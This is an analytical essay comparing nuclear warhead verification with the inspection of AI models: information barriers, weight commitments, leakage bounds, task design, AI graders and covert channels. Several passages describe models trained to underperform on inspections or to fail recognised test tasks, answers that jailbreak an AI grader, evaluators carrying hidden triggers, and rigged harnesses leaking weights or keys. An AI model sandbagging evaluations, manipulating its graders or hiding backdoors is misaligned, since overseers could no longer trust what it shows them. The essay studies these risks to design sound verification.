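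Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, ran 100 checks with a similar system on a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. The ball matched its own template every time, by a good margin. This shows that the measurement was repeatable, but not that the system would reject a fake. They also write that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. Sandia has still kept developing TRIS. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that keeps the two separate computers.

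### What a template gains and costs

In an attribute check, both sides know which properties the equipment tests. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, point out that the list of attributes may be sensitive because it has to describe real warheads. If the equipment instead compares the item with a template, the inspectors can accept a match without knowing any of the underlying numbers.

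Templates are also better at catching fakes. Scrap plutonium may pass a mass threshold, but to pass a template check, a host would have to reproduce the warhead's whole radiation pattern to within the detector's resolution. A cruder detector records fewer secrets but makes the pattern easier to imitate.

The main drawback of a template check is that the template has to be stored. It is a lasting record of a real warhead, and the host has to protect it for as long as the treaty runs, whereas an attribute check can erase all its data once the light comes on. A template check also can't be used on any type of warhead without an accepted reference. Inspectors may want to see the equipment reject something, in case it always shows "match". Tewell leaves open whether the host needs to demonstrate a rejection.

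### A comparison that never records the secret

TRIS and CIVET both recorded a secret spectrum and then tried to contain it. Hamel (2019), in *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, warns that any system that records a spectrum carries some risk of leaking it, even behind an information barrier. Several groups have therefore tried to design measurements in which the secret never appears in the data.

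The most ambitious version is a physical form of zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented these proofs for mathematical claims. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) uses a physical one to show that two objects are the same.

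The method sends a beam of neutrons through an object onto a row of detectors. Each detector is a glass tube filled with gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays until someone compresses the gel. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

Because bubbles accumulate, the host can load the detectors in advance. In an invented example, the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector, which is what the beam would produce with nothing in its way. A detector behind a thick part of the reference warhead would gain 500 bubbles, and one behind a thin part would gain 900. The host, working alone, preloads the first detector with 700 bubbles and the second with 300, so the preloads form a negative of the warhead's image. If an identical warhead then goes into the beam, every detector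 ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, and the image is flat.

The random noise in the result must also contain no information about the warhead. Both the preload and the new bubbles follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, and the sum of two Poisson counts is another Poisson count. The total has a mean and variance of 1,200 regardless of the warhead's design. An inspector could have produced equivalent data with a random number generator, so the measurement reveals nothing new about the warhead.

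If the object is a fake, the image is no longer flat, and its pattern may reveal something about the host's objects, so a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets.

The host could also try to cheat by preparing preloads that fit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector requires the host to supply one set of detectors for each item, including the reference, and decides at random which set goes with which item. If the host brings nine fakes and one genuine reference, with nine preloads to fit the fakes and one to fit the reference, it succeeds fully only if the inspector pairs the reference with its own preload, which has a 1 in 10 chance. If the equipment also has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the host's overall chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Three independent rounds would reduce it to about 0.7%, provided the inspector chooses beam angles and energies at which the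 fake looks different.

In the protocol of Philippe and colleagues, the inspector can take some of the detectors home to test before the inspection, and can have others reset and checked in the beam afterward. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reported the objection that the inspector has no access to the preloads or the detectors, which undermines confidence in the measurement. This seems overstated given those checks, but the inspector must still accept preloads they will never see, and relies on the random pairing to make cheating risky.

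The 2016 experiment used aluminium and steel instead of nuclear material. The team arranged two-inch cubes of the metals in a pattern, hid them under a hood and placed seven detectors behind them. Each arrangement spent about 40 minutes in the beam, split into ten exposures that the team added together. The matching object gave a flat result within the expected noise. The team then tried four fakes. The equipment clearly detected a pattern with left and right swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth fake, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a much weaker result. A genuine object would give a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests, so this fake would have passed under a rule that rejected only one genuine object in 100. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small.

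The experiment used one viewing angle and one neutron energy. It also highlighted a slow leak of information about the warhead. The host bases all its preloads on its earlier images of the warhead, so every preload repeats any random error in those images. Over many inspections, an inspector could average out the other noise and recover some of that error, which depends on the warhead. The host can reduce the leak by making the earlier images more precise.

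### Telling one isotope from another

Fast neutrons scatter in almost the same way from most heavy elements. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) argues that a host could therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with depleted uranium or reactor-grade plutonium and still pass a test like the Princeton one. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead used resonances, the energies at which each isotope absorbs radiation strongly.

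Vavrek and colleagues passed a beam of high-energy photons through the object. Uranium in the object absorbs some of the photons at uranium's resonance energies, and the rest continue to a foil that also contains uranium. The foil absorbs and re-emits them, and detectors measure the re-emitted photons. Because this measurement depends on both the object and the foil, and only the host knows the foil's exact composition, the inspector cannot easily calculate the amount of uranium in the object. But the inspector can compare two objects measured with the same foil.

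The test objects were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, and the fakes had lead in place of some or all of the uranium. Measuring each object took about an hour. Three fakes with all the uranium replaced differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half replaced differed by 4.6. A repeat measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7, below the alarm threshold of 3. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the full spectrum from the foil. They estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check a realistic uranium warhead in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle, but would need about five hours for the hardest plutonium design they considered.

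Hecla and Danagoulian wanted to combine this sensitivity to isotopes with the secrecy of a flat image. They proposed using much slower neutrons and placing a mask in front of the warhead's plutonium core. The mask is thicker where the core is thinner, so every neutron passes through the same total amount of material. At most, the inspector learns an upper limit on the plutonium's mass, which the host can set high enough to be uninformative. They tested the method only in simulations, where reactor-grade plutonium stood out clearly and a check would have taken seconds with a compact neutron source.

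In May 2026, another group including Danagoulian published measurements on real uranium in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). They fired pulses of neutrons at the object and timed their arrival. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time gives the energy. An electronic circuit counted only the neutrons that arrived in two short periods. One period matched a resonance of uranium-235, and the other, used for comparison, matched no resonance of either main uranium isotope. The inspector sees the two counts and the measuring times but never the full spectrum. The circuit has about 500 large, ordinary components and no software, so both sides could check it far more easily than a modern chip.

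The team used a thin foil of uranium enriched to 91.7% uranium-235 as the reference and a plate of depleted uranium as the fake. Another sheet of uranium, placed in front, stood in for a secret mask. The runs lasted from 26 minutes to just under two hours. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the fake, a difference of about 6 standard deviations.

The 6-sigma figure excludes one day when the neutron source was unstable. The team later corrected that day's data with a digital instrument, and the corrected ratios differ by about 3.6 standard deviations, which is a weaker detection. The two materials were also close to opposite extremes. The ratio depends on how much uranium-235 is in the beam, so a thicker plate of less enriched uranium might have come much closer to matching. The team did not test plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong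 shape.

### Where the first reference comes from

All of these methods can show that an object matches the reference, but none can show that the reference is a real warhead. If a host supplies a fake as the reference and then ten identical fakes, even a perfect zero-knowledge system will report ten matches. This is the initialization problem that Britain and Norway left unsolved.

The usual proposal is to let the inspectors choose the reference themselves. In Hecla and Danagoulian's version, the inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a warhead at random from one of the missiles, and both sides guard it together from then on. The warhead should be real, because a country's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. The inspectors could also take several warheads from different missiles and compare them. Any mixture of real warheads and fakes would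 show up as a mismatch, so the inspectors would be fooled only if every warhead they picked were fake. If one warhead in ten were fake and the fakes were identical, a single random choice would be fake 10% of the time, but three choices would all be fake only about once in a thousand.

This is a good argument for warheads on missiles, but it is much weaker for retired warheads and others in storage, because the host gives up nothing by keeping a fake in a warehouse. It also depends on access to missile bases, and New START, which gave American and Russian inspectors that access, expired in February 2026. Tewell suggests attribute measurements as another way to establish the first template, but the template would then have the same weaknesses as the attribute check. Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open, because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country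 has handled its warheads.

### Fixing the identity of an AI model

A model is a file, and computers can compare files exactly. The main tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of bits. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash under a strong modern function. The host can therefore commit to its weights by giving the inspector a hash of them. The inspector cannot read the weights from the hash but can detect whether the host later substitutes another file.

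Glaser and colleagues used a commitment to protect a warhead template. They stored the template as 12 numbers on a punched card. At the first inspection, the equipment calculates and displays the card's hash, and the inspectors write it down. At each later inspection, they check that the hash is the same. The inspectors never see the numbers, and the host cannot change them without the inspectors noticing.

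Short secrets need extra protection, because an inspector could guess the numbers, hash each guess and look for a match. The 12 numbers on the card add up to a fixed total, so only 11 have to be guessed. If the inspector could narrow each one to 16 candidates, there would be about 18 trillion combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would finish in about five hours. Glaser and colleagues therefore left room on the card for 208 bits of secret random padding, called a salt, which the host chooses. The inspector would have to guess the salt as well as the numbers, which no computer could do in a practical amount of time.

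The same method would work for weights. In the invented example of the one-terabyte model, the host would hash the weights together with a secret salt and give the inspector the hash before the inspection. The equipment inside the barrier would then read the weights and the salt, recalculate the hash and report only whether it matched. At one gigabyte per second, this would take about 17 minutes. The equipment would also have to make sure that the copy it hashed was the copy that answered the test questions, or the host could show it one file and run another.

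The salt would be useful even though nobody could guess a trillion weights. Without it, anyone who already had a copy of a model could hash that copy and see whether it was the one the host had declared. A thief could confirm that stolen weights were genuine, and a rival could discover that a secret military system was a public model. Unsalted hashes from two sites would also reveal whether both were running the same model. Using a new salt each time prevents this, but then the inspector cannot compare the hashes directly, so the equipment has to make the comparison behind the barrier.

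To check a deployed model, the inspector could choose one of the computers that serve users and have the equipment hash the weights there. A match with the tested model's hash would show that the model in use was the one that passed. The check would also make it harder for a host to weaken a model for the inspection and restore it afterwards, because the restored model would have a different hash.

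### Why an exact match is too strict

Unlike a warhead template, a hash has no tolerance for small differences. Changing a single bit in a trillion-parameter model produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters.

Developers change their models for ordinary reasons, and often compress them to make them cheaper to run. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8, for example, shrinks a one-terabyte file to half a terabyte and changes almost every stored number, although the model may answer most questions much as before. A little extra training also changes the hash, whether it fixes a fault or restores the model's help with cyberattacks. If the host updated its model every week, the inspector would see constant mismatches and learn very little from them.

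Compression is fairly simple to check. The host commits to both the original and the compressed file, and the equipment compresses the original again behind the barrier and checks that the result is identical to the compressed file. This requires a compression method that always gives the same output for the same input. Repeating extra training would be harder, since the equipment would need the training data, much more computing power and a training process that gives the same result each time.

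Otherwise, the two sides could put the same questions to both models and accept some difference in the answers. This is closer to a warhead template and has a similar weakness. Two models could agree on 99% of ordinary questions and differ only on cyberattacks, just as two objects can look alike to fast neutrons but contain different isotopes. The inspector would have to choose questions that reveal the differences that matter, and keep those questions secret from the host.

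An exact match can also be misleading. The hash of the main weights file would still match if a developer changed the model's behaviour by adding a small file of extra weights or by giving the model new instructions or tools. The commitment therefore has to cover everything that affects the answers, including the software that runs the model.

### Which model the host declares

A commitment proves that the tested model is the one the host declared, but not that the host declared the right one. A host with a dangerous model could commit to last year's weaker model and submit that for testing, and the hash would match every time. Warhead inspections have the same weakness, since a fake warhead would match a fake reference.

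*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without intrusive physical inspections. This approach has the same limit, since inspectors can use the cryptographic record to hold a state to its declarations but need other evidence to find an undeclared warhead.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of taking a warhead from a missile would be taking the model from a service that the host depends on. If the service has millions of customers, replacing its model with a much weaker one would be costly, and people might notice. But inspectors would learn only that the public model is genuine. The host could keep a stronger model for its own researchers or army without harming the public service, whereas putting a fake warhead on a missile weakens the deterrent. It would be better to take the model from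 computers that the host uses for its most important work, perhaps those that consume the most power, but inspectors would first have to know where those computers are.

Inspectors would also have to arrive quickly. Replacing a warhead on a missile takes a trained crew and heavy equipment, but a host with a fast connection could replace a one-terabyte model in minutes, possibly before the inspectors entered the site.

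## Deciding what the evaluation tool may report

Once both sides have settled which model the equipment will test, they have to agree on what it may report to the inspector. The harness could report the model's answers, its result on each task, its total score or just a verdict. Any of these could reveal some of the host's secrets, so the host needs to know the most that each could reveal, even if the inspector has rigged the harness.

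### An upper limit on what leaks

If a run can end in *k* ways that the inspector can tell apart, the inspector learns at most log₂(*k*) bits from it. The outcome sorts the possible secrets into at most *k* groups, and the inspector learns only which group contains the real one. If there are two equally likely outcomes, the inspector learns one bit, which halves the possibilities. A series of *n* runs has at most *k*ⁿ possible sequences of outcomes, so it reveals at most *n* × log₂(*k*) bits.

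This leakage bound comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves it for the usual measure of information, which averages over all possible secrets. A program leaks the full amount only if the secret completely determines the output and every output is equally likely. Many programs leak far less. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks one guess at a random 64-bit password. Its yes-or-no answer could reveal one bit, but the answer is almost certain to be "no", so on average it reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

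Averages can also hide a serious leak. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) describes a program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight and very little otherwise. By the average measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays safe, yet an attacker has at least a one in eight chance of learning everything. Smith proposes measuring how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret on the first try. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) argues, however, that the ranking of two programs can reverse depending on what the attacker already knows about the secret.

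An inspection treaty doesn't have to settle this dispute, because log₂(*k*) is a ceiling under both measures. That ceiling also covers attackers with other aims. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) defines a worst-case measure, maximal leakage, that stays the same whether the attacker makes several guesses, needs only an approximate answer, or decides what to look for after seeing the output. For repeated runs, *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) derives limits on the total leakage from the leakage of each part, assuming that one run's outcome does not influence another's. The count of *n* × log₂(*k*) doesn't need that assumption, so it still applies when an inspector chooses each test after seeing the last result.

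In the invented example, the host's model takes up 8 trillion bits and the inspector has 200 tasks. For the last row of the table, the inspector receives 1,000 full answers, each 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments that a model reads and writes) long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits.

| What the equipment reports | Possible outcomes | Most it can carry | Runs needed to carry 8 trillion bits |
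|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 8 trillion |
| Pass, fail or no result | 3 | 1.58 bits | about 5 trillion |
| Exact score out of 200 | 201 | 7.65 bits | about 1 trillion |
| 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 100,000 to the power of 1,000,000 | 16.6 million bits (about 2 megabytes) | about 480,000 |

The figures hold even if the inspector has hidden a program in the harness that reads the weights and tries to leak them through the verdict. At one bit per run, the program would need far too many runs to send them all. But *k* has to include everything the inspector can observe, such as how long the run took, and the bound doesn't hold if the equipment has an output channel that nobody counted.

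Real answers contain much less information than the last row allows, because language is predictable. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed chatbot conversations to about 9% of a maximum calculated this way. At that rate, the 2 megabytes would shrink to less than 200 kilobytes. The host still has to plan for the full 2 megabytes, since a rigged harness could replace the answers with arbitrary tokens.

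Data centres can apply the same reasoning on a larger scale by limiting the total data that leaves the building. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack.

### Why counting bits is not enough

The bound compares the output with the size of the weights, but some valuable secrets are very small. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 128 yes-or-no answers. If a rival had already copied the model in encrypted form, it could use that key to decrypt the whole terabyte of weights.

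A rigged harness that leaked one bit of a 128-bit key with each monthly verdict would reveal 120 bits in ten years, leaving the rival only 256 keys to try. If the harness could also report "no result", it could leak the whole key in 81 runs, or less than seven years. The host can guard against this by keeping keys out of the harness's reach and changing them more often than every 81 runs.

Distillation also makes a model's answers worth far more than their size suggests. A thousand worked solutions to difficult tasks would be useful for training a rival model, even though they are a tiny fraction of the size of the weights.

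Rinberg and colleagues looked for the smallest useful exchange between a strong model and a weak one. They used two models from the American company Anthropic, the small Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus. Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answered them, and Haiku tried again. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku had got wrong, Haiku now solved 23% to 72% in the easier sets and 7% to 38% in the harder ones.

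Haiku achieved most of this improvement without Opus's ten bits. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 23% with Opus's help. On competition mathematics it did slightly better alone, at 11% compared with 7%. Opus made the clearest difference on programming problems when it also wrote the questions, which raised the recovery rate from 36% to 52%. Opus could also see the correct solutions as it answered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a few verdicts could transfer a model's abilities, and releasing full answers is a much greater risk to a host.

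The verdict itself also reveals information, since a "fail" shows a rival that the host has a model with hazardous capabilities. An exact score reveals more, because a series of scores such as 22, 29 and 37 shows how fast the host's research is advancing. On a test of 200 tasks, a score of 0 or 200 also reveals the result of every task. The equipment can't hide the verdict from the inspector, whose job is to learn it, but the two governments can agree on who else may see it.

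### How often the verdict is wrong

Even an honest test with perfect equipment sometimes gives the wrong verdict, because 200 tasks are only a sample of what a model might face. If a model's true success rate is *p*, meaning the share it would solve of an unlimited supply of similar tasks, the chance that it solves exactly *x* out of 200 is

C(200, *x*) × *p*ˣ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ˣ

where C(200, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* tasks from 200. The model passes if it solves 39 or fewer, so the limit corresponds to a success rate of 20%.

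A model with a true rate of 15% should pass, but about 3.35% of the time it scores 40 or above and fails. A model with a true rate of 25% should fail, but it passes about 4.05% of the time. Near the 20% limit, the verdict is little better than chance, and a model at exactly 20% passes about 47% of the time.

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a model had to solve fewer than 36 tasks to pass, the 25% model would pass only 0.7% of the time, but the 15% model would fail almost 14% of the time. A wrongful "fail" could cause a diplomatic crisis, and a wrongful "pass" could leave a dangerous model in use.

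Using more tasks reduces both error rates. With 800 tasks and a limit of 160, each falls below 0.1%. This takes more of the host's computing time but reveals no more information, because the output is still one bit whether the harness runs 200 tasks or 20,000.

The extra tasks have to be different from one another, though. Suppose the 200 tasks are 20 groups of ten near-copies, and a model that solves one task in a group solves all ten. The test then has only 20 independent tasks and a limit of four. The 15% model would fail about 35% of the time, and the 25% model would pass about 23% of the time. Inspectors who write many small variations of the same cyberattack task would have this problem and might not notice it.

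Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a pass. If the host could demand a new test with fresh tasks after every "fail", a model at 25% would have about a 12% chance of passing at least one of three tests. The two sides therefore need to agree before the first run on how to combine repeated results.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether 20% is a sensible limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even reliable proof that a model scores below some number leaves open whether the rule addresses the danger that worried the two governments. A model that solves only 10% of the tasks could still be dangerous if those are the tasks that matter most for causing harm.

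### Who chooses the tasks

If the inspector could write tasks without restriction, they could use the test to extract secrets. Suppose the host has trained its model on classified documents about its submarines. The inspector could ask in 200 different ways whether a certain submarine can dive below 400 metres, and have the harness score "yes" as correct. The equipment would still release only one bit, but that bit would reveal how the model answered their question.

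Smith explains why an inspector gains so much from choosing the questions freely. Someone who tries *k* passwords can distinguish at most *k* + 1 possibilities, since each wrong guess rules out only one password. An inspector with a movable mass threshold can halve the possibilities each time and so distinguish 2*ᵏ*. With 20 questions, the password guesser can distinguish 21 possibilities and the inspector about a million. Each answer reveals at most one bit in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who designs the questions.

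Remedying this by showing the host all the tasks beforehand would let the host train the model to recognise and fail them, which takes much less effort than teaching the model to solve them.

*Query budgets.* Limiting the number of runs is a partial solution. With twelve runs a year and three possible outcomes, the inspector could learn at most about 19 bits a year. Such a budget is easy to enforce, and it should count verdicts instead of questions, because only verdicts leave the barrier. But it doesn't stop the inspector from using those 19 bits to learn the host's most valuable secrets. It also restricts honest inspectors. If the host updates its model every week, twelve runs will cover fewer than a quarter of the versions.

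The host could also demand that the inspector fix the year's tests in advance, so that no test can depend on an earlier result, though this may help less than the host expects. Boreale and Pampaloni show in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* that an attacker with a fixed plan can learn as much as one who adapts, if the fixed plan can be longer by a factor of up to the number of available actions. If the treaty allowed only five kinds of test, an attacker with a fixed plan would need at most five times as many tests.

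*Sealed test sets.* The inspector could instead keep the tasks secret and give the host only a hash of them before the run. The equipment would check the tasks against the hash and open them inside the barrier. This prevents the host from preparing for the tasks, provided the equipment can hide them from the owner of the building, which is hard to do. But the host can't check that the tasks are legitimate.

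Random checks would help. Say the inspector brings 400 sealed tasks, the host picks 200 at random to open and read, and the equipment uses the rest. The threshold also gives the host some protection, because one improper task changes the score by only one point. If the inspector expects a score of about 30 on legitimate tasks, they would need around ten improper ones, all built around the same question, before the verdict depended on the answer. The chance that the host's random check misses all ten is less than 1 in 1,000. The drawbacks are that the inspector uses up 400 tasks for each test of 200, and the host learns what kind of tasks to expect next time.

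*Agreed generators.* The two sides could also jointly write a program that produces new tasks from a random number. Each side would contribute half of the number and commit to its half before seeing the other's, so neither could control the result. The program might, for example, build a small simulated computer network with a randomly placed security flaw, which the model would have to break into. The host can read the program to check that it will never produce a task about submarines, and the inspector gets new tasks every time.

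However, the host can also run the generator privately, as often as it likes, and train the model to fail at problems like the ones it produces. Generators also suit some subjects better than others. A program can produce and score simulated computer break-ins, but it would struggle to invent realistic laboratory problems in biology.

Combining methods is probably the best of these options. The equipment could run one set of generated tasks and one set of sealed tasks, and report "fail" if the model reached the limit on either. A host that had trained its model against the generator would still have to get past the sealed tasks, and the output would remain one bit. With 200 tasks in each set, a model with a true rate of 15% would have two chances to fail wrongly, which would raise the probability of a wrong "fail" from 3.35% to about 6.6%. Using more tasks would reduce it.

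### The grader inside the barrier

Inspectors cannot read the model's answers, so something inside the barrier has to mark them. This is simple for some tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer to retrieve a hidden password. A few lines of code can check whether the model's answer matches the password, and both sides can read that code and agree on what it does. Multiple-choice questions are equally easy to mark, but they are a poor test of whether a model can carry out a real cyberattack.

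Other tasks require judgement to mark. A plan for a laboratory experiment can be worded correctly in many ways, or it may sound convincing but fail at one step. A keyword search would mark such answers badly, and human experts would have to read the material that the barrier is supposed to hide. The remaining option is to have another AI model mark the answers.

Small marking errors can greatly change a model's chance of passing when its success rate is near the limit. Suppose a grader misses one in five correct solutions but makes no other mistakes. A model with a true success rate of 25% would appear to have a rate of 20%, and its chance of passing would rise from about 4% to 47%. If a grader instead accepted 5% of wrong answers, a model with a true rate of 15% would appear to have a rate of 19% and would fail the test about 42% of the time. Before the inspection, the two sides therefore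 need to measure the grader's error rates on answers that experts from both countries have already marked, and adjust the limit to account for them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further and propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both countries build together and trust to carry out the whole evaluation. It would have direct access to the weights, run repeated experiments, give the model extra training where necessary and output only a result that both sides consider harmless. The bot could therefore do work that neither country would let the other's experts do. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such systems were then one to four years away. They said the systems' usefulness would depend on whether they could be made competent, trustworthy and resistant to attack, and warned that a model capable enough for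 a task might not be trustworthy enough to be given it.

If one country trained such an evaluator, the other would have to worry about a hidden trigger, such as a rare phrase that makes it mark everything as wrong. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading a trillion weights, the way they could by reading a few lines of code. Joint training would help only if both sides could check the training data and process.

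The tested model's answers can also manipulate the evaluator that reads them. A host could train its model to end every correct solution with text that causes the evaluator to mark the solution wrong. Scher and Thiergart single out susceptibility to this kind of manipulation, known as jailbreaking, as a weakness that developers would have to fix first. An inspector could reduce the danger by giving the evaluator only the effects of an answer, such as whether the simulated computer was compromised.

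A corrupt grader is mostly a risk to the inspector. If the host controlled the grader, it could make every test meaningless. If the inspector controlled it, the grader could produce a false "fail", but it could reveal very little about the host's secrets in one run because the output is still one bit. It would therefore be reasonable to give the inspector more say in the grader's design and the host more say in the part of the equipment that limits the output.

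### What evaluators need to see

So far the harness has only sent the model questions and scored its answers. Many evaluators think this is too little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next token. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all the model's internal calculations and train it further.

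Each level of access helps with a different source of error. The model's written reasoning can show whether it failed a task because it could not do it or because it refused. Token probabilities make measurements less noisy, so the evaluator gets more information from the same number of tasks. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. This matters most if the host has taught its model to perform badly, because a little training on similar tasks may restore the hidden ability.

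Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with too little access produce more false negatives, where a dangerous ability goes undetected, and some false positives. They draw on published research, company reports and discussions with experts, but did not measure how many dangerous abilities black-box tests miss. Their work is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Scher and Thiergart write that effective evaluations may require extra training or access to a model's internals. They doubt that evaluators will always be able to prove they have brought out a model's full abilities, and think this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

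Giving outside evaluators deeper access increases a company's risk. Charnock and colleagues mention that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from its token probabilities alone. An information barrier changes this trade-off because it separates what the harness can read from what the inspector can read. The harness could have full white-box access and still output only "pass" or "fail", with the same one-bit limit as before. But the host would risk more if the barrier failed, since a harness that had read the weights could leak the model itself and not only its answers. A harness that trains the model also needs far more code than one that only queries it, and both sides have to check all of that code.

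### What a one-bit answer costs

Deeper access inside the barrier does not replace an evaluator who can examine and interpret the results. In an ordinary evaluation, people read the model's answers, notice when something has gone wrong, correct the test and run it again. This takes time even when they can see everything. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer access periods let evaluators adapt and debug their tests, and report that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

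Much of this is impossible behind a one-bit barrier. A "pass" could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, that the harness cut off its answers too early or that the grader expected a different format. A broken harness that marks every answer wrong would give the same score of 0 as a harmless model. Most such faults lower the score, which favours the host.

The two sides can catch some of these faults with control tasks. The harness could include 20 harmless problems of similar length and format that any modern model should solve. If the model solved fewer than 18, the equipment would report "no result" instead of "pass". Adding this third possible result raises the limit on leakage from 1 bit to 1.58 bits per run, which seems worthwhile. But a host could train its model to solve the control tasks and fail the hazardous ones, so the control tasks mainly guard against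 accidents.

A full rehearsal on a public model would catch more. Because the model's weights are already public, both sides could watch the entire test, read every answer and repair the harness before testing a secret model. They could also train one copy of the public model to exceed the limit and check that the equipment reports "fail" rather than always reporting "pass". The remaining risk is that the secret model differs from the public one in some way that breaks the test, for example by using a different format for its answers.

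Inspectors might also ask for a slightly wider output, such as four bands (0–19, 20–39, 40–59 and 60 or more), which would carry 2 bits. The bands would distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one, helping the inspector decide how soon to return, but they would also reveal a rough measure of the host's progress. It makes sense to add an outcome only if the treaty attaches a different action to it. If scores of 5 and 25 both lead to another inspection in six months, the inspector does not need to know which one the model received.

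However the bands are chosen, an information barrier keeps evaluators from making unexpected findings. An evaluator who reads a model's answers may notice a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. A barrier reports only the results that the two governments agreed on, so a model that is poor at cyberattacks but very good at something worse would pass an inspection that tested only for cyberattacks.

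## Listing the ways that weights and data could leave

The one-bit limit on a verdict holds only if nothing else leaves the equipment. The room where the test runs will also contain power cables, spare disks, clocks and people, and any of these could carry information out. Before a host lets the inspector's harness near its weights, the host's security officer needs a list of these routes. For each one, the officer has to estimate how much information it could carry and work out how to detect and stop a leak.

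### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the data leaking to the program's owner. In an inspection, the host is the customer, the harness is the program and the inspector owns the program. Lampson noted that a customer who gets wrong results can use them as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign, so the host can't count on discovering it afterwards.

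A program that is blocked from opening other people's files may still send a signal through anything it does that an outsider can observe. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are places the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have. His example was the bill for its services, which could carry a few bits or tens of bits even in a restricted format. Covert channels are not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer it shares with others. In his lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov adds power consumption and describes timing channels as transmitting information by when something happens rather than what happens.

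Covert channels are hard to close because, as Lampson pointed out, a program with any effect on the system, however small, can use it to send a message reliably. A smaller effect only makes the message take longer to send. Even permission to read a file can be enough, if the computer locks the file during reading and another program can detect the lock. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. A cluster that runs a trillion-parameter model is far more complex than that, so the security officer should expect the list to be incomplete.

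Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, where the program may not call any other program. He judged this impractical, since even a request to the operating system is a call. He replaced it with a rule called transitivity, under which any program that the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. The confined program must also keep no memory between runs. For the remaining channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides beforehand what will appear in each channel, such as the size of the bill or the running time. The operating system enforces these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. A customer who finds that too burdensome can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

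The host can try to close or mask every channel in an inspection except the verdict, which it must not control. The verdict has to stay open, and the leakage bound limits how much information can leave through it.

### From the largest route to the smallest

The table lists the main ways that weights and data could leave, assuming that the invented one-terabyte model is spread evenly across 16 chips and that the test takes up to an hour.

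| Route | Most it could carry | How a leak would show | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network link of 10 gigabits per second | The whole model in about 13 minutes | Unexplained outgoing traffic | No outgoing link, or a hardware limit on its speed |
| Removable storage and returned equipment | The whole model | A missing or swapped part, or no sign at all | Nothing with memory leaves |
| Crash report from one chip | About 60 gigabytes | A file much larger than usual | Fixed error codes and no copies of memory |
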